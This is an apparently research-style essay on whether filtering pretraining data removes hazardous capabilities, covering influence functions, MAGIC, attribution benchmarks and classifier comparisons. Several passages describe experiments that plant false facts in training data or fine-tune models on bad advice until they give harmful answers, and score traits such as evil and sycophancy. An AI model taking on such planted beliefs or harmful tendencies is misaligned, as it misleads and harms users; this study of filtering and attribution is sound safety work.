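Small errors grow when extrapolated this far. Suppose document filtering slowed the smallest medical model tenfold and the largest 30-fold. If the slowdown kept growing as a power of compute, it would reach about 290-fold at the scale of Grok 4. If the smallest model's slowdown were fivefold instead, the prediction would be about 1,200-fold. A twofold error in one small model would therefore change the prediction by a factor of about four, even if the power law held.

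In both of these invented cases, the filtered frontier model would still predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with at least 1,000 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model. The filter would have a very large measured effect, yet the model could still know a lot of medicine. Token filtering might leave it knowing much less, but the 7,000-fold slowdown reported for that method already relies on extrapolation, and applying it to larger models would require more.

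More small runs can't settle whether the trend continues. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* makes the general point that researchers have to check predictions across scale with larger experiments. A company already planning a frontier model could run a useful check for about 2% of the cost of the final training run, by training one filtered and one unfiltered model, each with a hundredth of the final model's compute. The remaining 100-fold gap in compute would be within the range where Khaddaj and colleagues found good agreement, although their largest model had only 760 million parameters.

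## Influence functions as a prediction of retraining

Training small models is a poor way to estimate how capable a particular large model would have been without some of its data. Influence functions instead start from the large model and extrapolate from the effect of slightly reducing a document's weight to the effect of removing the document. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. The extrapolation works very well for removing one data point from a simple model but is much less reliable for removing a whole subject from a language model, and the derivation helps explain why.

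### Deriving the estimate

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for its loss on training example $i$. Training on $N$ examples looks for the weights that minimise the average loss,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Now give one example, $m$, an adjustable weight by subtracting a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of its loss:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,J(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)\,\big].$$

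At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, with solution $\theta^*$. At $\varepsilon = 1/N$ the example's loss cancels out of the average, so the model learns nothing from it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon \nabla \ell_m(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\varepsilon$. Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

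$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} - \nabla \ell_m(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Finally, let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question (the query). By the chain rule, removing example $m$ changes it by about

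$$f(\theta_{-m}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\;\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m(\theta^*).$$

The example gradient $\nabla \ell_m$ points in the direction in which the loss on example $m$ rises fastest, and removing the example moves the weights that way. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move further where the loss is nearly flat, because the movement barely raises the loss on the other examples. The query gradient $\nabla f$ converts the movement into a change on the test question. If $f$ is a loss, a positive result means that the model would do worse without the example. The estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the results for its members.

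A model with a single weight shows how accurate the formula can be. Suppose the weight is one number that has to predict 100 measurements with the smallest total squared error. The best choice is their mean, say 10. If we remove one measurement with a value of 30, the formula predicts that the mean falls by 0.200, and it actually falls by 0.202. If we remove 25 measurements with a value of 30, the formula predicts a fall of 5, but the mean falls by 6.67. Even in this ideal case, the estimate is too small by exactly the fraction of the data removed, because removing a quarter of the data also removes a quarter of the curvature of the total squared error, while $H$ still describes the full dataset.

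### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that there is only one minimum, and that the change in the data is small. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets the first two conditions if it includes a standard penalty on large weights. Neural networks generally meet neither, because they have many minima and developers usually stop training before reaching one. The starting weights influence which minimum a run ends up near.

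At such a stopping point, $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, an approximation to the curvature that is never negative in any direction. They also add a small positive constant $\lambda$, called damping, to its diagonal so that $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ always exists. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, so every practical method also approximates the inverse.

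These compromises make the estimates less accurate. *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*, a 2020 paper by Basu and others, found that the estimates often failed to match retraining. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

### What the estimate means instead

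Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

- Retraining starts from fresh weights, whereas the formula describes small movements around the finished model.
- Damping holds the weights close to where they already are.
- If the original training stopped early, further training without the example changes the model partly because it has trained for longer.
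- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- The calculation of the inverse is only approximate.

In networks for several tasks, including a small language model, the first three causes accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the solution of

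$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell_m(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ is the finished model and $D_i$ measures how far the new model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's. In words, make the finished model worse at example $m$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

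For five networks trained on images of handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples one at a time. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, which is no better than guessing. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99.

The PBRF is good enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but claims about filtering depend on a different quantity, $Q$. A filtered model starts from fresh weights and never had the knowledge. The PBRF describes pushing a finished model away from an example while protecting everything else, which is closer to unlearning. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more data, and that the gap between starting afresh and starting from the finished model grew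 too.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions as estimates of real retraining. They show that shifting each trained model by its influence estimate produces models distributed approximately like those trained without the example. Their proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but it requires training to run long enough, with shrinking steps, to settle into a local minimum, and it leaves out movement along directions in which the loss is completely flat.

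On this view, tests that remove one example are "not broken, just noisy". Removing a single example changes the distribution so little that the difference between two runs is mostly chance, so even a perfect estimate would seem inaccurate. This noise could partly explain the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found, because they came from 20 removals per network.

A later experiment suggests that both groups are partly right. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) removed 50 training examples, one at a time, from a small language-model task with 1,024 examples, and repeated each comparison with 50 pairs of random seeds. After averaging over the seeds, the estimates' rank correlation with the measured effects was about 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for an earlier one. Both methods did clearly better than chance but were far from accurate, although some noise presumably remained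 in the measured effects even after averaging.

### Scoring the estimates against retraining

Researchers now mostly remove many examples at once, which produces a larger effect to measure. The standard yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Retrain a model on each subset, usually with several seeds, and record its average output on a query.
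3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many queries.

In symbols, for subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and influence scores $\tau_i$,

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation}\Big(\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big[\mathbb{E}_s\, f(A(S_j, s))\Big]_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

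where $A(S_j, s)$ is the model trained on subset $S_j$ with seed $s$.

An LDS of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means the predicted order has no relation to the actual one. Because only the order counts, a method that predicts every effect at a tenth of its true size can still score 1.

These tests have mostly used two approximations. One, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a million-by-million curvature matrix with two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which makes the calculation feasible for large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its estimates, too, are meant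 to approximate the PBRF.

The other approximation comes from *TRAK* (2023). It treats the network as linear, uses random projection to shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers, and averages over several trained models. A mathematical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), finds that treating the network as linear adds substantial error, but that TRAK can still separate very influential examples from unimportant ones. Shrinking the gradients too far can destroy even that distinction. The analysis covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, so it doesn't fully apply to large networks.

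Scores for these methods are moderate. In tests by Li and colleagues on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.39. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues started with EK-FAC and refined the inverse step by step. This raised the LDS to around 0.5 in many settings, and often to 0.6 when they averaged over several models. The largest gain was on an image network, from 0.25 to 0.6, so part of the earlier error came from a crude inverse, not from influence functions themselves. Still, at a rank correlation of 0.5, the estimates typically account for only about a quarter of the variation between retrained models.

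### How much of the error is noise

Some of that shortfall comes from the yardstick. Step 2 needs the average output over all possible seeds, but researchers can afford only a few runs per subset. The leftover randomness makes every method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the rank version behaves almost identically. With $R$ runs per subset,

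$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/R}},$$

where $\nu$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of data.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\nu$ by retraining thousands of times on random halves of each of three datasets. They found that $\nu$ was 3.43 for an image network trained from scratch, 0.19 for a fine-tuned text classifier and 0.39 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. On the image network, a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Their proposed correction estimates the noise from as few as two runs per subset and reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retraining runs.

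Noise explains much less of the error for language models. On GPT-2, EK-FAC averaged over ten models had a measured LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. Dividing out the noise raises that only to about 0.48, so much of the error comes from the method itself.

The three values of $\nu$ apply to removing half of the data. Removing less would have a smaller effect against the same noise, so $\nu$ would be larger. For pretraining a large language model, $\nu$ is unknown because estimating it takes repeated runs.

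### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, the method Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, avoids the assumptions about minima altogether. It treats training as a long calculation that takes in a weight for every example and produces a finished model, and it differentiates that calculation exactly. Training consists of repeated updates

$$\theta_{t+1} = h_t\Big(\theta_t,\; \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)\Big),$$

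where $B_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$, $w_i$ is the weight on example $i$ (normally 1), and $h_t$ is the update rule. MAGIC starts from the query gradient at the finished model and goes back through the updates one at a time. At each step it works out how the weights $w_i$ in that batch affected the query through that update, and then passes the gradient back to the step before. The sum over all steps is the true derivative of the query with respect to each example's weight, with no Hessian to invert and no need for training to have converged.

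When Ilyas and Engstrom retrained ResNet-9, a small image network, without random sets of 1% of its training images, MAGIC's predictions of the retrained models' losses had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on instruction data and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97 on this test, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, while the older methods' predictions were the wrong order of magnitude before rescaling. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was dropped, up to 20%, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation.

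The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have turned out without the removed data, given the same seed and data order, so seed noise doesn't affect its predictions, whereas EK-FAC and TRAK estimate the average over seeds. When only 1% of the data is removed, seed noise probably swamps most of the effect they could predict.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the measurement with ten image networks and four fine-tuning runs of a 92-million-parameter language model. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every query. To reduce this computation, they measured a smaller number of well-chosen combinations of queries and reconstructed the rest. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries.

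| Backward passes | Images, 1% removed | Images, 5% removed | Language, 1% removed | Language, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

MAGIC loses most of its advantage with a tenth of the passes. A benchmark like WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so exact scores for each one would take thousands of times as much compute as training the model. A single pass can compute scores for the average loss over the whole benchmark, but the result applies only to that average.

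The language model's scores are almost perfect even with 5% of the data removed, while the image network's fall noticeably. The image networks were trained from scratch, whereas the language model was fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint on only 2,048 examples. Such brief fine-tuning presumably changes a model so little that its response to removing data is nearly linear. If so, the language results are the least relevant to a hazardous subject, which a model learns throughout pretraining.

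MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has to produce a well-behaved change in the outcome. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often got around this by training normally for a few hundred steps and analysing only what came afterwards, but the method then can't account for the data in those first steps. MAGIC removes an example by setting its weight to zero and leaving everything else in place, but developers who filter data usually replace it with other text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The effect of the replacement text has to be estimated separately.

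Researchers have applied the approximate methods to much larger models. Li and colleagues compressed stored gradients enough to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. A batch of 1,000 queries took about 14 minutes and 1.3 terabytes of storage. On GPT-2, the compressed scores reached an LDS of 0.34, not far below EK-FAC's 0.39, and took five minutes instead of 20 hours. At 7 billion parameters and above, the retraining needed to compute an LDS required too much compute, so Li and colleagues checked whether one extra training step on the top-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely. This tests the effect of adding data, not removing it. They leave validation at the scale of pretraining to future work.

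### Removing a coherent group

Nearly all of these scores come from removing examples at random, whereas a filter is meant to remove everything on a subject. If 1,000 documents state a fact, dropping a random 1% of the data removes only about ten of them. Even if only ten documents state it, dropping a random half of the data removes all ten about once in a thousand draws. A method can therefore have a high LDS even if it can't predict what happens when a subject is removed completely.

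In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the harder case of removing groups of examples. They used five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits, and built groups that should make the estimate fail. In some groups, the examples shared a feature or formed a cluster. In others, they all had a strong influence on the same test case. The researchers built 1,700 groups per dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each one.

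The estimates ranked the groups very well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the estimates were often far off in size, and mostly too small, except for groups whose removal improved the model's loss on the test case. These results held for different strengths of the penalty on large weights.

This is encouraging for identifying which of several data sources matters most, but less so for estimating how much ability would be left after removing data. The models were all logistic regressions, which have the single minimum that the derivation assumes. Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples showing that neither the good ranking nor the underestimation always holds.

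They did find a better formula, which recalculates the Hessian on the remaining data. Its predictions were close to the real effects on most of the datasets they checked. In the earlier example with the mean of 100 measurements, it gives the exact answer, 6.67. But it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group removed, and it still estimates how the finished model would shift, so for a neural network it would not account for retraining from fresh starting weights.

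### Two documents that teach the same fact

Koh and colleagues mention a more basic reason why a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' individual effects. Removing a whole cluster matters a lot, even though removing any one member may hardly matter if the others remain.

Suppose that two documents each teach a model the same fact with probability 0.9, independently, and that nothing else in the data does. The model fails to learn the fact only if both documents fail, so it knows the fact with probability

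$$1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99.$$

Removing either of the two documents lowers the probability that the model has learned the fact from 0.99 to 0.90, a drop of 0.09. The first-order estimate for removing both is the sum of the two drops, 0.18, which would leave the probability at 0.81. But with both removed, the model has no source for the fact, and the probability falls to zero.

The derivative gives the same answer as removing the documents one at a time. If document $i$ with weight $w_i$ teaches the fact with probability $0.9w_i$, then

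$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.9w_1)(1 - 0.9w_2), \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial w_1}\bigg|_{w_1 = w_2 = 1} = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09.$$

There is no approximation error in this 0.09, so a perfect version of MAGIC would fail in the same way. With more documents it gets worse:

| Documents teaching the fact | Chance the model knows it | Predicted drop if all go | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
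| 2 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.00045 | 0.99999 |

Influence functions are therefore most misleading about the facts a model has learned best. In a hazardous domain, the basics may appear in thousands of documents, each with almost no influence, while an obscure detail appears in one document with a large influence. Adding up the scores for all the documents in the domain would give a reasonable estimate of how removing them affects the model's grasp of the detail, but would predict almost no effect on the basics.

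A developer could in principle measure the slope along the curve instead of extrapolating from one end. In the two-document example, reducing both weights together steepens the slope from 0.18 at full weight to 1.8 at zero, and the average of those two slopes is exactly 0.99. But measuring the slope at zero requires training a model without the documents, which influence functions were supposed to avoid. Training one model with the hazardous data at half weight would be a partial check, but it also requires a full training run.

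Some groups behave differently because an ability needs several documents together, as when one explains the first half of a procedure and another explains the second. If the model can do the task only after learning both halves, removing either document lowers its ability from 1 to 0, and the sum predicts an impossible drop of 2. On a test where a fifth of the questions depend on such pairs, the sum would predict a drop of 40 percentage points when the true drop is 20.

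If the hazardous documents mostly repeat one another, the estimate understates how much filtering reduces the model's ability. This error is on the cautious side when a developer is predicting what a filtered model can do, but it could also lead the developer to keep dangerous data. If the documents mostly complement one another, the predicted ability is too low, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the filtered model is safe. A real subject contains both kinds of document in unknown proportions, so developers can't correct for the error by adding a safety margin in one direction.

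### From a loss to a completed task

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not directly predict whether a model can complete a long task. Influence methods require a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights. The tests above used the loss on a passage, the margin by which a classifier scores the right label above the others, or the probability of a single next token. Success at a long task is a yes-or-no outcome that depends on hundreds or thousands of tokens and on what the model does after it makes a mistake.

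A small error in the predicted success rate per step can become a large error in the predicted success rate for a whole task. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of its attempts at a task with 20 steps that must all go right. If an influence estimate predicts that filtering lowers the rate per step to 97%, but retraining would really lower it to 90%, the forecast for the whole task is 54% and the true figure is 12%. If the estimate errs the other way, a developer would expect the model to finish 12% of its attempts when it would really finish 54%.

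Real tasks are more forgiving than this, since a model can notice an error, try another approach or look something up. That makes the forecast harder, because loss on a reference solution measures only how well the model predicts that particular solution. A filtered model might have very high loss on it and still complete the task another way.

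## Whether influence scores find the data behind an ability

Influence scores could help a developer choose which documents to filter out even if they predict the size of the effect badly, because the right documents only need to rank near the top. The scores also depend on what a document teaches the model, not on its topic, so they could in principle find text that builds a dangerous skill without mentioning the danger. A filter based on topics would miss such text.

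Researchers check these rankings by teaching a model facts whose sources they know and seeing whether the scores identify those sources. They also delete the top-ranked documents, retrain the model, and see whether it loses the ability. The two methods often give conflicting results.

### Invented facts with known sources

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark for the first kind of check. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on made-up facts, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it. In one task, the model learns that an invented function always returns a certain value. In the other, it learns arbitrary sorting rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. The test questions use phrasing that doesn't appear in the training documents.

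If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them ranked in the top $N$. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35. When Yu and colleagues added documents phrased like the test questions but about unrelated functions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method had recall above 0.32.

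Plain keyword search with BM25 did well on both tasks. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The search was easy because an invented function name is a very rare word that appears in both the question and its sources. Many hazardous facts may be just as easy to search for, since they involve obscure technical terms. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* relies on such terms.

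### Why the scores lose the source

Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the poor recall. The first is dilution. A document's score averages over all its tokens, but only a few state the fact, so noise from the rest obscures their effect.

The second is that the usual loss gives almost no weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

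$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary training loss. The right side contains the gradient of the negative log-odds, which doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. The factor $1-p$ does shrink, from 0.5 for a token the model gives a 50% probability to 0.01 for one it gives 99%. A model that has learned a fact well is confident about the tokens that state it, so the ordinary gradient is small on those tokens. This probably explains part of the damage from repetition, because 50 documents make the model more confident than one does.

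The two corrections are to use the log-odds gradient and to average only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tests, the two corrections together raised recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

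The best number of tokens to keep differed between the tasks, and a developer who doesn't know the true sources can't tune it. The corrected scores are better than the originals for finding sources, but they no longer estimate the effect of removing a document, because the model didn't train on the log-odds loss. They therefore can't replace the effect sizes needed for a counterfactual claim.

Yu and colleagues also tested the scores on real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. Changing the loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both corrections together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, so the change of loss seems to be the more general improvement.

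### Looking for sentences that a filter removed

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on pretraining, where the sources are ordinary sentences. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported particular facts. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the full model presumably needed the removed sentences to answer them. They then scored about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring ones came from the removed set.

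To focus the scores on the construction, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct version ("The boy hurt himself"). The table gives the best result for each setting in the largest models.

| Removed material | Removed sentences in top ten | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
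| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

K-FAC is a simpler version of EK-FAC, and TrackStar approximates the curvature differently. A third method, which compares gradients and ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. Keyword search was perfect on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the reflexive pronoun.

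The results for facts are far better than chance, since only a tiny share of the 5 million sentences support any one fact. But they are too low to base a filter on. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only one half. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled all gradients to the same length, and they think these fragments ranked highly because the scaling gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

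For grammar, most of the top-ranked sentences from outside the removed set still looked relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Whether such a sentence counts as an error depends on what the scores are for. Dai and colleagues found that deleting indirect evidence of this kind lowered accuracy, so a test that counts only direct examples as correct may wrongly treat some useful sentences as errors. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without the sentences their scores had picked out, so they don't know which of those sentences the models used. They also trained with only one random seed.

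### Deleting the top of the list

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on short factual statements, with ten supporting statements for each fact they tested. They checked whether each method found the supporting statements and whether deleting the statements it ranked highest made the model lose the facts. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, keyword search placed 87% of the supporting statements in its top 50, while LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, placed under 4% in its top 50. Yet after the top ten statements were deleted and the model was retrained, it got 29% of the facts right when LESS had ranked the statements, compared with 39% when keyword search had. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

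LESS may therefore have found statements that influenced the model even though they didn't state the fact. Alternatively, its deletions may have damaged the model more generally. The reported results include no random deletion to rule that out.

In another test, Jiao and colleagues taught the models false facts, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada" in half the training examples with that answer. The models then gave the false answer to new questions that shared few words with those examples. This makes keyword search much harder, and the gradient methods mostly did better. Jiao and colleagues then deleted the ten examples each method ranked highest for each false answer and retrained the models. The largest model still gave the false answer to 27% of the test questions with keyword search, 1% with one gradient method and 33% with another. Such a large gap between two similar methods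 makes it hard to trust a single score without retraining.

Deletion has worked less well in experiments that are closer to filtering a whole subject. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) ranked pretraining text by its influence on toxic completions, deleted up to 10% of it and retrained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch. Toxicity fell by at most 10%. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting half of the documents cut toxicity by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 21%.

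Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how models learn to decline unanswerable questions. They deleted the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that influence scores ranked as most harmful to this behaviour, which should have strengthened it. In four models, this worked no more reliably than deleting random examples, and sometimes it weakened the behaviour. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in random ones. The scores had found examples that could be used to change the model, but not reliably by deleting them, which is all a data filter can do.

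The results seem to depend on how many examples support the behaviour. Deletion worked when about ten statements supported a fact, and failed when the relevant text was spread through the dataset. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 45% of the time. Deleting the most influential 20% of examples lowered this to 40%, while deleting a random 20% barely changed it. But training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as many harmful answers as training on the full set. A hazardous subject covered in thousands of papers is probably more like the bad advice than like a fact stated ten times, so deleting the most influential papers would leave a model plenty to learn from.

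### Scoring a trait instead of an answer

Part of the problem may be the question that influence scores answer. They usually measure a document's effect on one particular piece of text, so they tend to favour documents that share its wording or incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, target a general trait instead. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the model's activation on a text $x$, the score for training example $m$ becomes

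$$\nabla\big(v^{\top} a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m.$$

This is the ordinary influence formula with the strength of the trait in place of the loss on an answer.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence scores pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The new scores pointed to text about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories, most of it from the harmful half of the data.

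Kowal and colleagues then deleted examples from four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and retrained. On all four, their method separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. A version that is 20 times faster skips the gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the trait direction. It was competitive on some datasets, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples, such as mistakes in school mathematics, were unlike the test.

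The lower-compute version also worked on real conversations. Fine-tuning on a full public dataset raised a model's harmfulness score from 0.5 to 2.3 on what appears to be a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that this version rated safest kept the score to 0.8, with no loss of conversational ability. This is a modest success, because the model was hardly harmful to begin with.

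The experiments covered evil and sycophancy, which are tendencies rather than technical skills. To use the method on a weapons-related ability, a developer would need a direction that represents that ability. Such a direction might exist for a subject like virology, but it is less clear that one exists for working out why an experiment failed.

### Topic classifiers and influence scores

Developers who filter hazardous text today use keywords and classifiers, which judge a document by its content. Filtering by content has large practical advantages. A classifier can run before training begins, a person can check its mistakes, and its labels don't depend on which model the developer trains next.

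Influence scores require a model that already has the ability. Matlin and colleagues note that near-chance accuracy limits attribution, so a small proxy model that can't answer hazardous questions would be of little use. The developer might have to train a large unfiltered model first, which filtering was meant to avoid. Using another model's scores is a poor substitute. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on one dataset and sometimes negative on the other two.

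Another disadvantage is the compute required. When Jiao and colleagues chose general pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity took 11 times as much compute as random selection. A classifier that rated educational value took only 1.07 times as much as random selection and produced a slightly better model, which averaged 50.6% on seven tests, compared with 50.3% for gradient similarity and 49.8% for random selection.

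Jiao and colleagues also hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and tested how well each method could find them. In a harder version, they added safe look-alikes, in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every unsafe conversation above every safe one. The influence scores come from a 1-billion-parameter model.

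| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The look-alikes hardly affected the classifiers but made the influence methods much less accurate. A filter for weapons knowledge would encounter many look-alikes too, including safety guidelines and vaccine research. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a vaccine paper can teach virology that is also useful for harm, while a refusal doesn't teach a model to comply.

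Better labels didn't always lead to a safer model. In the version without look-alikes, Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 conversations each method ranked highest and retrained. Deleting LESS's picks left fewer fully unsafe answers than deleting WildGuard's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Some of the differences were small, and the retraining was evidently noisy, since deleting another method's picks raised the share of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%.

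Paulo and colleagues found something similar. When they mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did worse, but the two methods changed the model's behaviour about equally. When all of the advice was bad, deleting the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, while deleting those EK-FAC selected gave the drop of five points. A classifier seems better at identifying what a text is about, and influence scores add some information about which harmful texts matter most.

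Topic filters miss some relevant text, and better labels won't necessarily fix this. For example, the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used could easily pass a guide to troubleshooting a laboratory procedure that keeps failing, because it might contain too few of the listed terms. Filters can also miss short passages inside documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from brief quotations in English documents.

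Such gaps are hard to notice if the same classifier chooses the test material. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that they could have missed gaps in part of their evaluation, where one classifier both filtered the training pages and sorted the test pages. A subtopic the classifier failed to recognise would stay in the training data and be missing from the medical test text, so the filter would look more complete than it was.

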